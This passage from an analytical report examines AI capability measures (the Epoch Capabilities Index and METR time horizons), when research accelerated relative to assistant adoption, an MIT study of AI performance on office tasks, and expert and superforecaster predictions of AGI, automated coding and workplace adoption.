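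Improvements that spread between laboratories can raise the group's R above one even if each laboratory's own R is below one. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain another 0.4 from each other's. The pair's R is then 1.1, so improvements grow as they pass back and forth, although they would fade in either laboratory alone. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

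Improvements can spread between AI developers through publicly sold coding agents, as well as through published papers and researchers who change jobs. A developer can prevent its best model from spreading improvements through sales by keeping the model to itself. But when a developer does sell a coding agent, only a few dozen customers matter for this spread: the other organisations that build AI models. Selling the same agent to millions of people adds little beyond the revenue that pays for the next model.

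## Timing of capability and adoption, and what forecasters expect

If revenue from assistants speeds up research, a surge in use should lead to faster progress, after a delay while developers order chips and train models. Since ChatGPT appeared, progress has sped up twice, first across the frontier as a whole and later at Anthropic. Only the timing of the first acceleration fits this expectation.

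### Two measures of capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index compares models that have taken different tests. Epoch AI gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and chooses the values that best fit

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here α measures how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, so an early model and a recent one can be compared on one scale even if no single benchmark suits both. Only differences between index scores are meaningful, because the zero point is arbitrary.

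METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes in 50 per cent of attempts. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks, from single steps that take a programmer a few seconds to research problems that take experts eight hours. METR times people on the tasks, runs a model on the same ones and fits a curve to its success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A model with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task in minutes.

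Horizons are much shorter when the work must be reliable. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the AI critic Gary Marcus praised the care that went into METR's tasks but objected to using human working time as a measure of difficulty. A task can take a person all day because it is tedious, yet it may be easy for a computer.

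The measure has now reached its upper limit. To find where a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and it has few that are long enough. It considers values above 16 hours unreliable, so it lists Claude Mythos Preview's horizon only as "at least 16 hours". *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities of public models were also getting harder to measure. METR has tried a second measure, the expenditure horizon, which is based on when an agent becomes more expensive than a person. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, it is very informative about what AI can do alone but says very little about how much AI speeds up human researchers.

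### Which rose first

The table combines Epoch AI's scores, METR's time horizons, OpenAI's announcements about ChatGPT and the Census Bureau's estimates of the share of firms that use AI. METR later cut its figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

| Date | Best Epoch index score | Longest METR horizon (50%) | ChatGPT weekly users | US firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 126 | 4 minutes | – | – |
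| Autumn 2023 | – | – | 100 million | 3.7% |
| December 2024 | 142 | – | 300 million | – |
| August 2025 | 150 | 3.6 hours | 700 million | 9.7% |
| Spring 2026 | – | At least 16 hours | – | 21% (broader question) |
| September 2026 | 167 | – | – | – |

Epoch AI dates the first acceleration to April 2024. After that month, the best score rose by roughly 15 points a year instead of 8, or about 90 per cent faster. ChatGPT was then 17 months old and already had more than 100 million weekly users. Anthropic orders computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. If other developers do the same, a 17-month delay is about what one would expect if ChatGPT's success had paid for the faster progress. Business use of AI grew mostly after the acceleration, from fewer than one firm in 20 in autumn 2023.

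A change in training methods fits the dates nearly as well. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely available model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. That was five months after Epoch AI's date, but that date is approximate because it comes from fitting two straight lines to scattered scores. OpenAI must also have developed the method before it released the model. METR's horizons also began to grow faster in 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January 2026 update, puts the older pace at one doubling every seven months (about 3.3-fold a year) and the newer one at about tenfold a year. It forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of spending on computation.

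These explanations are compatible. Researchers could have invented the method without any customers, but using it at scale takes a lot of computation, and ChatGPT had made investors willing to pay for that. The order of events doesn't show how much the idea contributed and how much the money did.

The second acceleration, which METR measured at Anthropic, began around October 2025, before the company's revenue run rate more than tripled in early 2026. METR does not attribute the acceleration to faster growth in training computation. Here capability seems to have improved first, with customers following. But Anthropic's revenue had already been growing about tenfold a year, and earlier customers may have helped pay for the experiments and agents that its researchers used.

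The size of this second acceleration is also uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two of METR's own reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration.

The wide business use of AI in 2026 cannot have caused the acceleration of 2024, though developers' expectation of it could have. We cannot tell from the dates which of several earlier events mattered, because ChatGPT's launch, the investment boom and the work on reasoning models all fell within about two years, and there is only one such period to study.

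### Gradual progress on office tasks

Many capability measures rely mostly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at the MIT FutureTech group tested a much wider range of work in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They wanted to know whether AI models suddenly go from failing at a kind of task to succeeding (a crashing wave) or improve a little at a time on most tasks (a rising tide).

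The researchers started from the US Labor Department's list of work tasks and kept those on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10 per cent of the time. For each task they wrote up to two realistic examples, with all the necessary information, and gave each example to five of 41 models. People with experience of the work then rated the answers from 1 to 9, as a manager would. A 7 means the answer is just good enough to use without edits, an 8 that it matches an average worker's, and a 9 that it is better. The final data contain more than 60,000 ratings of answers to 12,078 examples from 6,648 tasks.

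Across all models, 60 per cent of answers scored at least 7, and 27 per cent scored 9. Success fell by only 6.6 percentage points when a task was ten times as long. The steeper curve that Mertens and colleagues calculate from METR's data would imply a fall from 60 to about 34 per cent. Progress also appears broad and gradual. Newer models improved about equally on short and long tasks, and the best models' success on 90-minute tasks rose from 60 per cent to just over 70 between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025.

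In the same data, the length of task a model can do at a fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which sounds faster than METR's trend. This is mostly because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. Raising success from 60 to 70 per cent adds 0.44 to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), while making a task ten times as long subtracts only 0.27. Over 15 months, that gain makes the tasks a model can do at a fixed success rate about 43 times as long (10^(0.44/0.27)), which is a doubling every 2.8 months. On METR's curve, where a tenfold longer task subtracts 1.08, the same gain would make them only about 2.6 times as long. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track the success rate itself.

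If progress continued at the same pace, models would succeed on most of these tasks 88 to 97 per cent of the time by 2030. Mertens and colleagues regard this as an upper bound, because growth in computation may slow.

The setup may partly explain why the curve is flat. Models wrote a single answer of up to 700 words and did not have to open files, question colleagues or recover from their own mistakes, all of which matter more in long projects. One serious bug can also ruin a program, while a report with one weak paragraph may still be usable. In *How will AI automation hit*, Murray quotes Mertens's warning that the success rates do not mean that a corresponding share of tasks "can or should be automated today".

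Gradual improvement is consistent with all three claims about assistants. Capability can rise smoothly with or without customers' help, so a smooth rise cannot show whether the causal claim or the by-product claim is correct. The level of performance gives some support to the sufficiency claim. Raters accepted 60 per cent of answers, while Americans used AI in only about 6 per cent of their working hours, so existing models have a lot of room to spread. However, much of the gap may exist because real work rarely comes with all the information in one prompt.

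If training on users' conversations were the main source of progress, models should have improved most in jobs where people use assistants most, such as programming. Mertens and colleagues found broadly similar gains across job families, with a few exceptions. This is modest evidence that user data is not the main driver, but revenue from assistants could still be, because developers can spend it on general improvements.

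### What the forecasts assume

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with the best records in forecasting tournaments). Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

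- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median was 2047. The question allows any route to AGI, but the words "commercially available" exclude a system that its developer uses only in-house.

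The panel also estimated how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35 per cent chance that AI would rank with electricity, 24 per cent that it would rank with agriculture and 11 per cent that it would rank with the rise of humans. The last two add up to a 35 per cent chance of change at least as large as agriculture brought, which is close to this report's meaning of transformative AI. The AGI answers imply only about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), so some experts may expect AI to be transformative without meeting the institute's demanding definition of AGI. The comparison is rough, because one figure is an average and the other combines medians.

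Questions about what panellists will say are easy to misread. In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of the panel would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of progress by the end of 2030. Someone could expect 23 per cent to choose "rapid" and still be almost certain that most would not. The institute revised its report after critics pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

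AI Impacts has asked large numbers of published AI researchers when AI will reach two milestones. In its 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date partly to economic deployment. But AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions, so the 69-year gap probably reflects the wording more than respondents' views about adoption. Neither question specifies how AI would reach the milestone. AI Impacts conducted its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026.

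The AI Futures Project assumes that automated AI research drives progress. The milestone in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their reasons included faster growth in METR's horizons.

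By August the forecasters had two more ways to estimate when an automated coder would arrive. One extrapolates revenue to the level they think such a coder would bring, treating revenue as an indicator of capability, not a cause of it. The other, which they trust most, extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo assumed that AI already doubled their speed, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings over 21 months and gives a date around May 2028. From August on, the AI Futures Project made all its forecasts conditional on developers going as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland also shortened the stages after the automated coder to allow for AI that automates chip production and the wider economy. His forecast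 doesn't include broad automation before those stages.

The newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), is much earlier. The forecasters were responding in November to METR's assessment of Anthropic. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on the AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The forecasters relied more on METR's report than on any other evidence, so if METR has overestimated the acceleration at Anthropic, their dates are probably too early.

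A forecast is harder to use when it doesn't define what it predicts. Lee (2026) notes in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* predicted "AGI 2027" in October 2026 but didn't define AGI, so it gave no way to score the prediction.

None of these forecasts estimates how much later the milestone would arrive if the public had no assistants. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes questions designed to test whether automated research will cause rapid progress. METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what would happen once AI could do such research. Asking forecasters a similar question about a world without mass-market AI products would directly address whether the spread of assistants leads to transformative AI.

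### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of AI capability have mostly been too low. Forecasting Research Institute (2025) found that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares many later predictions with what happened. Benjamin Todd, a member of the institute's panel, reports that he predicted a score of 32 per cent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, higher than most panellists' forecasts. AI had scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a major open mathematics problem, such as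 one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have yet to confirm the proof. Even in spring 2026, the institute's experts expected METR's 80 per cent horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

The AI Futures Project has done better, but its dates have moved in both directions. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, describes AI that takes over AI research. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline roughly matched Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) reports that a new version of the project's model, from December 2025, predicted that the automated coder would arrive around May 2031. The forecasters then moved their dates earlier three times in 2026.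 In August they judged that events were moving 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario, and that their largest error was expecting the public to pay more attention to AI than it had.

Even forecasters who focus on automated research were surprised by how much it appears to have sped up progress. Lifland and colleagues interpret METR's assessment to mean that AI has accelerated progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of an acceleration that large by November. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who also studies the subject closely, had expected a 1.15- to 1.3-fold acceleration this year.

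Forecasts of adoption have been more accurate. Todd reports that most panellists expected AI to assist with about 4 per cent of work by the end of 2025, while the actual figure was 5.7 per cent. He and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. These results suggest that forecasters have understood the slow pace of economic change better than the fast pace of research.

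That pattern comes from a small and uneven sample. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and many concern mathematics and programming, where progress has been fastest. The dates forecast for transformation itself have not yet arrived. The panel's wider record also does not simply favour the boldest predictions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the panel's forecasts were far more conservative than laboratory leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence, which have not come true yet either. Todd found that leaders' predictions for the next six months tended to come true in six to 18 months.

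The panel has also forecast adoption. AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* reports its estimate that 18 per cent of work hours in the United States will be AI-assisted by the end of 2030, up from 4.1 per cent when the institute asked. Reaching that share would require growth of about 26 per cent a year from the 6.3 per cent of mid-2026. If each of those hours saved as much time as it does today, productivity would be about 5 per cent higher than without AI (0.18 × 0.34 × 0.8), compared with at most 1.8 per cent in mid-2026. That gain would be welcome but not transformative. For AI to rival agriculture by 2040, as the experts think is possible, adoption would have to speed up greatly after 2030, or each AI-assisted hour would have to produce far more than it does now.
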